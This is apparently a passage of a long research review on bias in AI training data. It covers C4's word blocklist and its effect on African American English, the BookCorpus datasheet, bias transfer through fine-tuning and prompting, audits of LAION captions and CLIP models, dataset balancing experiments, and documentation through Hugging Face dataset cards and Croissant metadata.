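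The language filter may also have contributed. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators described themselves on an "about" page, and scored the sites with ten filters, including langdetect. All four language filters gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English, but the filters misjudged passages with unfamiliar names of people, places or products.

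### Removal rates by dialect and identity

Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely dialect with a program based on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely dialect | Pages lost to the blocklist | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

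For identities, they published a measure of association rather than removal rates. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

The blocklist removed pages containing words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", at a higher rate than pages containing words for race and ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. They also sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

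The 42% figure for AAE is less certain than it looks. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that the same program had identified as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages that the program rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23.0% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rap artists. Some of the "AAE" that the blocklist removed was therefore probably spam.

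Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 AAE pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. But even without the blocklist, AAE would have made up only 0.11% of the corpus, so most of the shortage must come from what Common Crawl collected and from the other filters.

Restoring the lost pages might not represent the dialect well. About 12% of the AAE pages in finished C4 shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech. The native speakers thought 51% of the pages where they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the AAE texts may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, but agreement among their three judges was low (a kappa of 0.19).

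### What the BookCorpus datasheet corrected

C4's filters had at least been published, but BookCorpus, a collection of novels used in training Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models, came with little more documentation than a paragraph and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for it about six years after its release. The creators had stopped distributing the files, but Bandy and Vincent got them through a security flaw in the creators' website and reported the flaw.

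| Original description | What Bandy and Vincent found |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once |
| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files below that length, and 98 empty files |
| Free books | Many books with notices forbidding redistribution |
| "Yet unpublished authors" | Authors who had published their own work on the website Smashwords |

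The training data for a model trained on BookCorpus was therefore much less varied than the accepted figure implied, and some books appeared in it up to five times. Romance made up 26% of the files, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords in 2021. Nobody appears to have asked the books' authors for permission.

Nearly a million of the 74 million sentences, about 89 per book, contained a word on the blocklist used for C4. Applying C4's rule to whole books would remove many ordinary novels along with the pornographic ones.

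Bandy and Vincent's datasheet estimates that the collection had about 3,490 authors, but the calculation mistakenly uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct number gives about 3,210. They acknowledge that much of their analysis is superficial, and they could not say who wrote the books. Still, comparing file names was enough to disprove a figure that researchers had repeated for years.

### How filtering affects models

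Dodge and colleagues predicted that models would work poorly on the kinds of text that filters remove, but did not test this. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a related filter. They took the finished C4 corpus, removed pages that the Perspective tool scored as toxic, and trained a new model on the rest. Their three thresholds kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages.

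They measured each model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts real text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The model trained on ordinary C4 had a loss of 4.77 on white-aligned tweets and 5.53 on AAE tweets, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.8% and 0.4%, respectively. Extra filtering increased the loss on both, but more on AAE tweets. It also created a gap in loss between texts about male and female actors, which the original model had predicted equally well.

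The filter did reduce toxic output. With the strictest filter, human raters' average toxicity score for the model's continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned prompts. These figures come from only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, but they suggest that AAE speakers gained some protection from toxic output while the model became worse at predicting their dialect.

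*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern with other methods of reducing toxicity. Crowd workers also judged the models' continuations of AAE text to be worse after detoxification. The paper argues that such systems push people to change how they write or to hide their identity.

This is good evidence that toxicity filters can harm a dialect, but it does not show how much harm C4's blocklist did. Perspective scores whole passages, while the blocklist matches single words, and Welbl and colleagues trained all their models on text from which the blocklist had already removed the pages with listed words.

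### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes from pretraining carry over into the fine-tuned model's decisions. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with two tasks. The tasks were guessing people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies and detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

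Bias before fine-tuning predicted bias afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, which seemed to support the hypothesis. But the pretraining and fine-tuning data could share the same stereotypes, so Steed and colleagues tried reducing the pretrained model's bias with a standard algorithm, adding random noise to the model, and skipping pretraining altogether. None of these changes had much effect on bias after fine-tuning. However much bias the algorithm removed, the final model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

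They then estimated how much each source of bias contributed:

log(final bias) = a + b × (bias before fine-tuning) + c × (bias in the fine-tuning data) + adjustments

For occupations, the final bias was the true positive rate for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in this ratio. The ratio rose only 0.5% when the pretrained model's bias was reduced by as much as the algorithm had reduced it for nurses.

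This suggests that developers should concentrate on the fine-tuning data, but simple repairs to that data also failed. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation barely changed the results. For toxicity, deleting all terms for groups, such as "gay", reduced bias only in models without pretraining. A pretrained model had apparently already learned how people on the web use the word. Pretraining therefore still affected bias, even though adjusting the pretrained model had little effect.

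Steed and colleagues did not change the pretraining text or test any dialect, and they warn that their results may not apply to African American English. Good examples can teach a model not to associate surgeons with men, but a small dataset may not be enough to teach it a dialect it has rarely seen. Their study therefore does not show that filtering a corpus like C4 is harmless.

### Replications and newer models

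*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) repeated the test from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and also attributed most of the final bias to the fine-tuning data. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) studied a different fix, in which developers first fine-tune the model on a task designed to reduce bias. According to Steed and colleagues, this can reduce bias in later tasks.

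People now often adapt a model by writing instructions in a prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied bias under this kind of adaptation in two Llama 3 models, Falcon and Mistral. They used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, or clearly referred to one. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. In every model, the biases measured with and without a task prompt had a correlation of at least 0.94.

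This is consistent with the earlier result, because the correlation measures whether the same occupations remain the most biased, not how biased they are. If a prompt halved every bias, the correlation would be 1. In the larger Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt. The smaller Llama and Mistral have identical results for that prompt in all eight columns of the paper's main table, which is probably a copying error.

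Sivakumar and colleagues also compared models before and after general instruction training. Bias fell somewhat, but the before-and-after correlation was above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. The two studies are compatible if a large dataset for one task can overwrite a model's stereotypes, while a prompt or general instruction training mostly preserves their pattern. People who use a model without fine-tuning it therefore have more reason to care about its pretraining data.

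### How newer text corpora report their filters

Developers publish their filtering rules in varying detail. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists rules for C4, its multilingual successor mC4 and Llama, but found none for GPT-3 or Google's GLaM. Even a complete list does not show whose text the rules remove. Learning that requires comparing the text before and after filtering.

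Deas and colleagues measured the share of African American English in 12 open corpora, including FineWeb, which is drawn entirely from Common Crawl, and the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma.

| Corpus | Pages identified as AAE |
|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

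The program's errors make the exact figures doubtful, but AAE was scarce in every corpus and scarcest in the one with the strictest selection. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAE than white mainstream English, so replacing a blocklist with a trained model does not solve the problem.

"Quality" filters can also favour particular subjects. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and sites that Reddit users link to. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Luca Soldaini, who led the work on Dolma, co-wrote the study, so some makers of open corpora are investigating these effects.

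*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic corpus whose filters still include a step named after C4, and evaluates those filters by text quality and the performance of the resulting models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) instead compares seven filters by how often they remove sentences naming men and women from Western and post-colonial countries. Corpus makers could publish a similar comparison for each filter they use.

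Corpus makers may also need less filtering than they thought. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough training, models trained on unfiltered web text did better than models trained on any filtered version, and that larger models reached this point sooner. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that in German, where less text is available, models trained repeatedly on a small, carefully selected set of pages beat models trained once on a larger set. If the first result holds for English, corpus makers could keep far more dialect text without making their models worse overall, though they would have to reduce toxic output in some other way.

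## How bias in LAION reaches image models

Image generators and picture search tools learn from images paired with text. The best-known public collections of such pairs come from LAION, a non-profit research organisation. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) presented about 400 million pairs, because no public dataset was then large enough to train such models from scratch. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with about 5.85 billion. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, learned from parts of it.

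### How LAION pairs pictures with text

LAION's makers used alt text as captions. Alt text is the description that a web page stores with a picture so that software can read it aloud to blind people. Website owners often leave it out or fill it with search terms to attract visitors. LAION's makers took the addresses of pictures and their alt text from Common Crawl, the web archive also used to build C4, and discarded pairs in which the text was very short or the picture's size was extreme.

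The LAION team then used CLIP to keep only the pairs that seemed to match. OpenAI had trained this model on 400 million image-text pairs that it never released. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, and its training brings the lists closer together when the picture and text belong together. Cosine similarity measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Schuhmann (2021) explained in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* that the team dropped every pair that scored below 0.3.

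Filtering with CLIP largely determined which image-text pairs went into LAION-5B. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the dataset's makers had about 50 billion pairs before this step, so they kept about 12%.

Any bias in CLIP can therefore affect which pairs the filter keeps. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested two captions for a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave a score of 0.28 to a caption that called her an astronaut and 0.31 to one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. LAION-400M's filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. The researchers made up the captions to show that such cases are easy to find, so the example does not show how often this happens. *Who's in and who's out?* examined a similar filter on another dataset and found that it more often excluded material about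 LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

### Audits of the captions

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They searched its captions for words about groups of people and counted how many of the matching entries also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. These made up 28% of the 37,769 entries for "Latina" and 34% of the 34,516 entries for "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. LAION had tagged 79% of those sexual "desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", so the count probably included some harmless entries. But the team also got pornographic pictures when they typed everyday words such as "aunty" into LAION's search page.

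Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then tested whether larger datasets are cleaner, as some developers had hoped. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, by sampling 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. They used the program pysentimiento to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive language, and a caption failed if any score was above 0.5.

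The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a rise of about 15%. The paper gives a more conservative figure of "nearly 12%", based on the top of the first confidence interval and the bottom of the second. At the higher rate, about eight million captions in LAION-2B-en would fail.

With 16 million captions in the sample, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION's makers also lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that LAION's makers drew on worse parts of the web. The program's scores are also rough. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption complaining that government spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call political. Nobody had checked how the program treats different varieties of English, and similar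 tools often misclassify African American English as abusive.

LAION tags pictures that may be sexual, and developers can use the tags to remove them. About 6% of the tagged pictures had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the untagged ones. Some of the untagged pictures were harmless but had violently sexist captions, which a filter that checks only pictures cannot catch.

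### Which faces the models call criminal

Hateful captions matter most if models learn from them. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 public models built like CLIP, some trained on LAION-400M and some on LAION-2B-en. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database of 597 people, all wearing the same grey T-shirt. The people had consented, been paid and chosen their own race and gender from a list. For each face, a model divided its confidence among eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

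The table shows how often two of the models put "criminal" first for men.

| Men | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million | Larger model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.5% | 79.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino | 98.1% | 51.0% | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White | 89.3% | 33.3% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Asian | 88.9% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 28.9% |

The paper's summary reports that training on the larger dataset raised the rate at which the larger model classified men as criminals by "65%" for Black men and "69%" for Latino men. These are percentage points, so the rate for Black men rose from about one in eight to three in four. In the smaller model, the rate fell. The gap between Black and white men still widened in both models, from 10 to 46 points in the smaller and from 4 to 16 in the larger, though it narrowed slightly in a third model. The smaller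 model's gap could hardly have been wide with the smaller dataset, because it classified almost every man as a criminal.

In the larger model, the extra data mostly replaced one insulting label for Black men with another. "Criminal" gained about 63 points, while "suspicious person" lost 65 and "human being" barely changed. The rise in "criminal" is therefore less dramatic than it looks. White women fared worse on "human being", which lost 56 points for them.

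Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or another model could reverse the results, and that they had no control over training details such as the number of passes through the data. Only one large model design was available in versions trained on each dataset. The audit is therefore good evidence that more data doesn't reliably remove such associations, but only weak evidence that it generally makes them worse. Developers who looked only at standard scores would have seen progress, since *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of this research, reports that the larger dataset improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5%.

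These audits were possible because LAION is open. OpenAI's original CLIP gave people offensive labels slightly more often than the model trained on LAION-400M, but nobody outside OpenAI can search CLIP's training data to find out why.

### What LAION changed

LAION's main changes concerned sexual and illegal images. For LAION-5B, it trained new software to tag sexual images. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that one version detected 96% of them and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless images.

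In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B contained links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, the following August (LAION, 2024). LAION used digital fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by child protection organisations, to find and remove 2,236 links without opening them. Many of the links were probably already dead.

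The replacement has two versions. One removes pictures that are almost certainly sexual and have suspicious words in their captions, about 1.1% of the original dataset. The other removes most sexual pictures, about 3% of the original. Users must now give their affiliation before downloading either version.

None of this addresses how captions describe different groups of people, except where captions were removed along with the sexual pictures. Old copies of the data also still circulate. LAION's *Questions, answered* says that the organisation cannot act on past releases that people share among themselves. The same problem kept withdrawn face datasets in use.

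### Labelling 200 million people

The early audits sampled captions or tested finished models. They could not establish who appears in the pictures, because LAION has no labels for the people in them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added these labels across the dataset in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, and some links no longer worked, so the team used the 91% of pictures it had downloaded by September 2022.

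1. A detection program drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million in all.
2. The team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because software could no longer judge gender reliably at that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures.
3. Three general-purpose models that can describe images labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team chose 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used most of them to train a faster program, which labelled the rest.
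4. For race and ethnicity, the team first searched captions for the names of countries and peoples, taking a million boxes for each of seven categories. It kept a box only if all three models agreed with one another and with the caption. That happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". A second program learned from 25,000 boxes per category, plus a set marked "unclear".

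A person checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. The program had drawn a box around something that was not a person in 10% and had missed someone in 7.5%.

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of its own test boxes, but the labels for those boxes came from the same three models. It matched human labels in two other datasets 95% and 90% of the time. The race classifier scored 87.4% on its own test.

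Two people labelled 648 pictures to compare the programs with human judgement. On race and ethnicity, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.638 between the program and the people, and 0.654 between the two people. The program therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very strong. The two people often disagreed over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern. On gender, the program never confused men with women, but it sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The team had picked the pictures to cover every category evenly, so agreement on a random sample could be lower.

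By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show white people, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The program labeled race as unclear in more than half of the boxes. It tended to mislabel white people this way, so their true share is probably higher.

### How crime words are distributed

Girrbach and colleagues collected every picture whose caption included one of 63 words about crime, such as "thief" or "fraud". They set aside pictures with unclear or mixed groups and compared each group's share of the rest with its share of the whole dataset:

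relative change = (share among crime pictures − share overall) / share overall

Suppose 100,000 pictures show people whose group is clear, and 1,000 of these have a crime word in the caption.

| Group | All pictures | Crime pictures | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 4,000 (4%) | 120 (12%) | +200% |
| White | 60,000 (60%) | 480 (48%) | −20% |
| Everyone else | 36,000 (36%) | 400 (40%) | +11% |

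White people appear in four times as many pictures with a crime word as Middle Eastern people do. But 3% of the pictures of Middle Eastern people have a crime word, compared with 0.8% of the pictures of white people.

The real changes were +206% for Middle Eastern people, +51% for Black people, +20% for Southeast Asians, +19% for Latinos and +13% for South Asians. The change was −22% for both white and East Asian people. A picture of a Middle Eastern person was therefore roughly four times as likely to have a crime word as a picture of a white person (3.06 ÷ 0.78), and a picture of a Black person was about twice as likely.

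The share of men rose by 57%. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because the larger a group's share is to begin with, the smaller the percentage by which it can rise. If 55% of the pictures show men, their share can rise by at most 82%, which would happen if every crime picture showed a man.

A crime word can appear near a face without anyone having called that person a criminal. The 63 words include "prosecution", which could describe a lawyer, "assault", which could describe a victim, and "battery", which could come from an advertisement. The Middle Eastern figure is also weak because the program learned that category from pictures, many of them probably news photographs, whose captions named places such as Iraq and Syria. If it learned to recognise news photographs as well as faces, it would find "Middle Eastern" people in the kind of picture where crime words are common anyway.

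Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 40% of those for images of Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women. Hateful captions, however, were more common with images of women than of men, partly because the detection program checks for hatred of women and also reacts to pornography.

The team also had a model write a new description of every person, and looked for topics that were unusually common in each group's descriptions. These included Islam, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for white women. Some results were accidental, such as an apparent link between Southeast Asians and the programming language Java, which shares its name with an Indonesian island.

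### From the dataset to the model

To find out whether models pick up these patterns, Girrbach and colleagues compared bias in the data with bias in the models for each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Each word appeared at least 100 times in the captions.

For each word, dataset bias was the share of women among captioned pictures that showed only women or only men. Model bias depended on how closely a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of each sex:

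model bias = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.25 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men, and the standard deviation is 0.03, its model bias is 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation puts all the words on a common scale.

The team then drew the straight line that best predicted model bias from dataset bias. R-squared measures how well such a line fits:

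R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line / squared errors of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average for every word gives squared errors that add up to 100, and the line's squared errors add up to 36, R² is 0.64. People often say the line "explains" 64% of the variation.

Dataset counts predicted gender bias in CLIP with an R² of 0.71 on test pictures from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other sets of pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the team generated about 100 pictures per word and counted the women in them, which gave R² values of 0.64 and 0.63. These results are the basis for the summary that dataset counts predict 60–70% of gender bias.

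Here, "explains" means "predicts". Nobody changed the data and retrained a model, so the result can't show how much bias would disappear if LAION had equal numbers of male and female sailors. The words that appear with "sailor", such as "navy", may matter as much as the word itself. Some of the match could also come from labelling mistakes, because the same model helped produce the dataset's gender labels and also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures.

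R² doesn't measure the size of the bias, and neither do the correlations that Sivakumar and colleagues reported for prompts. This matters because Stable Diffusion generated images of mostly men for many words whose images in the dataset showed mostly women.

The fit was also poor within narrower sets of words. Nearly all of the 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but the words that leaned furthest in the data were only slightly more likely to lean furthest in CLIP.

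The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the pictures paired with the words showed people who were not white. If a word had 100 pictures and three showed Middle Eastern people, one more such picture would raise that group's share by about a third, so the measured bias would be mostly noise. The study therefore could not measure how the dataset's most striking imbalance affects models.

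### Experiments that balance the data

Changing the data is the direct way to test whether it causes bias. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this for programs that recognise objects and activities. They selected training pictures so that each label, such as "cooking", appeared equally often with men and with women. They then measured "leakage", or how well another program can guess a person's gender from the labels alone, and compared the leakage from the correct labels with the leakage from the trained model's labels.

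Balancing the data made the correct labels reveal less about gender. But the model's predicted labels still revealed more about gender than they should have, and the model exaggerated the link between labels and gender about as much as one trained on unbalanced data.

One likely reason is that a picture shows more than its labels mention. If children appear more often with women and also often appear in pictures of cooking, a model can learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking, and then report cooking more often for women. A dataset can't be deliberately balanced for features that nobody has labelled. Training the model to hide gender from a second program that tried to detect it worked better, reducing the exaggeration while keeping most of the accuracy.

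*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether balancing the data reduces two kinds of bias in CLIP-type models. A model has a representation bias if it matches neutral text to pictures of one sex more often than the other, and an association bias if it links a sex with particular jobs. Including equal numbers of men and women in the data addresses only the first, because all the engineers could still be men and all the nurses women. The team's method, M4, adjusts the data for both.

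Further training on balanced data corrected representation bias well but had less effect on biased associations. Balancing also tended to make the models better at classifying pictures but could make them worse at finding the right text for a picture. This decline disappeared in models with a better design and cleaner data. In one such model, balancing raised success at finding the right text from 86% to 87% and accuracy on ImageNet from 77% to 77.5%.

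Both experiments suggest that the 60–70% figure is a poor guide to how much bias balancing could remove. Counts of men and women per word predict a good deal of a model's bias, but equalising them leaves other clues to gender in the data, so a developer who balances a dataset still has to test the model.

### Whether machines should assign race

Measuring how a dataset represents racial groups requires deciding who belongs to each group, and LAION is so large that only software can do this. Critics of ImageNet had objected to this use of software to infer a person's identity from a photograph.

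Girrbach and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that race has no basis in genetics, and that their seven categories mix skin colour, geography and ethnicity. They also made debatable choices about which countries to search for, such as moving Iran from the South Asian list to the Middle Eastern one and leaving out Israel and Afghanistan. Later researchers may treat the labels as facts. The gender labels allow only men and women, so they leave out non-binary people.

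They reply that people do perceive race, that models have learned to make such distinctions too, and that nobody can trace a stereotype to its source without labels for the appearance that triggers it. They describe the labels as perceptions and draw conclusions only about groups.

Perceived race is the right thing to measure when studying stereotypes, because a model that associates a face with crime is responding to how the person looks. It is less convincing as a measure of who is represented, and Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future collections let people describe themselves, as Sony's benchmark did.

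The labels and the programs that produced them could also help someone sort strangers by race. The team therefore provides them only on request, under terms that forbid surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling. The history of withdrawn face datasets suggests that such terms are hard to enforce. The restriction also does not cover the machine-written descriptions of each person, which are public. Many mention the person's sex, and one describes a speaker in traditional Middle Eastern dress.

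## How completely datasets are documented on sharing platforms

Researchers have audited ImageNet, LAION and other well-known datasets, but nobody will ever audit most of the hundreds of thousands shared online. A developer who downloads one often knows only what its makers wrote on the page that accompanies it. Hugging Face, one of the largest platforms for sharing datasets and models, calls this page a dataset card.

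### Dataset cards in 2023

Hugging Face suggests five sections for a dataset card: what the dataset is, how its files are structured, how people made it, what to consider before using it, and further details such as the licence. The fourth section covers biases, social impact and other limitations. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes templates that ask for free text, because their designers hoped writing it would make people reflect.

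In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 42% had no dataset card and another 27% had an empty one. The remaining 30.9% had a card with some text, and these datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads.

Yang, Liang and Zou looked at the platform at one point in time, so they could not tell whether good cards attract users or popularity leads to better cards, and they claim only a correlation. Popularity could come first because makers have more reason to describe a dataset that thousands of people use. A well-funded team may also produce both better data and a better card.

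The 82 most popular datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so the 95% figure also depends on very few datasets. On average, a dataset with a card had about 43 times as many downloads as one without. If all 82 had cards, excluding them would reduce that ratio to about seven. To test whether cards attract users, researchers could write cards for a random half of a group of undocumented datasets and compare the two halves' later downloads.

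Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of cards had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, the section on biases, social impact and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 70%. Some makers did use the section well, such as one who warned that women made up less than half of the speakers in most of the languages recorded.

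What people document about a dataset depends partly on what the platform asks for. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* checked 100 popular datasets, 25 on each of four platforms, and found that very few had more than half of the expected information. On two of the platforms, every dataset had a stated licence or terms of use, probably because those platforms have a standard place for them. On Hugging Face, only 48% of the datasets had either. Only two of the 100 datasets had documentation that listed a use to avoid.

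These figures are now old, and nobody appears to have counted the cards again. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, 23 times as many as in 2023. Only 10.2% had a language tag, and only 12.9% had a tag for their intended task. A dataset can have a good card without these tags, but they are among the easiest details to add.

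### What a Croissant record contains

A person can read a card, but software cannot easily compare thousands of them. Croissant, the metadata format whose extension can record annotators' demographics, is meant to solve this. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, maintains it. Google Research's *Croissant* explains that it builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. A record has four layers:

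1. Metadata about the whole dataset, such as its name, creator and licence.
2. Resources, meaning the files and where to find them.
3. Structure, or how the files divide into records and columns.
4. Machine learning semantics, such as which column contains the label.

With this information, a program can find a dataset and load it without anyone writing new code.

The responsible AI extension adds 20 fields, many of them based on the questions in datasheets and similar forms. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* links each field to a use:

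| Use | Fields |
|---|---|
| Understanding how people made the data | Collection method, type of method, original source, dates, missing data, cleaning |
| Judging the labels | Procedure, platform, analysis of disagreements, labels per item, annotators' demographics, labelling software |
| Complying with regulations | Filling in of missing values, other changes to the data, maintenance plan, sensitive personal information |
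| Assessing safety and fairness | Social impact, biases, limitations, intended uses |

Part of a record for the college that trains electricians might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| distribution | One file, applicants.csv | Software |
| recordSet | Test score (number), postcode (text), mark (text) | Software |
| rai:dataCollection | An entrance test and an unpaid trial week | The college |
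| rai:annotationsPerItem | One | The college |
| rai:annotatorDemographics | Instructors, all native speakers of the local language | The college |
| rai:dataBiases | Instructors may have taken hesitant speech for poor workmanship | The college, if anyone there suspects it |

Software can fill in the first two rows reliably. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a program that does this on the data owner's computer, which suits hospital records and other data that can't be uploaded to a public site. Its output matched trusted records 97–100% of the time. But the file doesn't show how the instructors decided on their marks.

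A standard field can still contain the wrong information. One of the extension's published examples is a record for ROOTS, a collection of text in many languages. Its entry for biases describes safety ratings of conversations, and appears to describe DICES, a chatbot dataset from another example. A program that checked only whether the field contained text would accept this entry.

### Adoption and the NeurIPS requirement

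MLCommons (2026) reported in February that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata. The Open Data Institute gives a higher figure, over 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. Both figures mostly reflect a few platforms' decisions to generate the records automatically. According to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, the platforms fill in only the core fields, so a dataset can count towards the 700,000 even if its makers wrote nothing about bias.

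NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tried to close this gap. In 2021 it opened a separate track for dataset papers and encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar forms. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* describes how the rules then grew stricter, beginning with a required explicit licence in 2022. In May 2026 the track's chairs announced that every dataset submission must include responsible AI metadata (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the chairs, also helped design the extension.

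Authors must complete five of the 20 fields: limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. They must also state whether any of the data is synthetic, which earlier datasets it came from, and how people or software collected, cleaned and labelled it. This last entry should include the instructions given to annotators and, where available, how far the annotators agreed. Omitting required fields may be grounds for rejection.

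Conference rules may well influence what people write. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers in journals that publish descriptions of scientific data. Social concerns appeared in 58% of the NeurIPS papers and 12% of the journal papers, and limits on how far the data generalises appeared in 65% and 8%. The comparison predates the new rule, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier ones, because subject matter also affects what a paper needs to cover. A dataset of rock samples, for example, may raise no social concerns.

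The new rule is better at catching missing information than wrong information. Reviewers check that the information is there, and an online tool checks that the file is valid, sufficiently complete and loads properly. Neither check would reveal that the college's instructors had misjudged newcomers unless the college disclosed it.

### What dataset papers leave out

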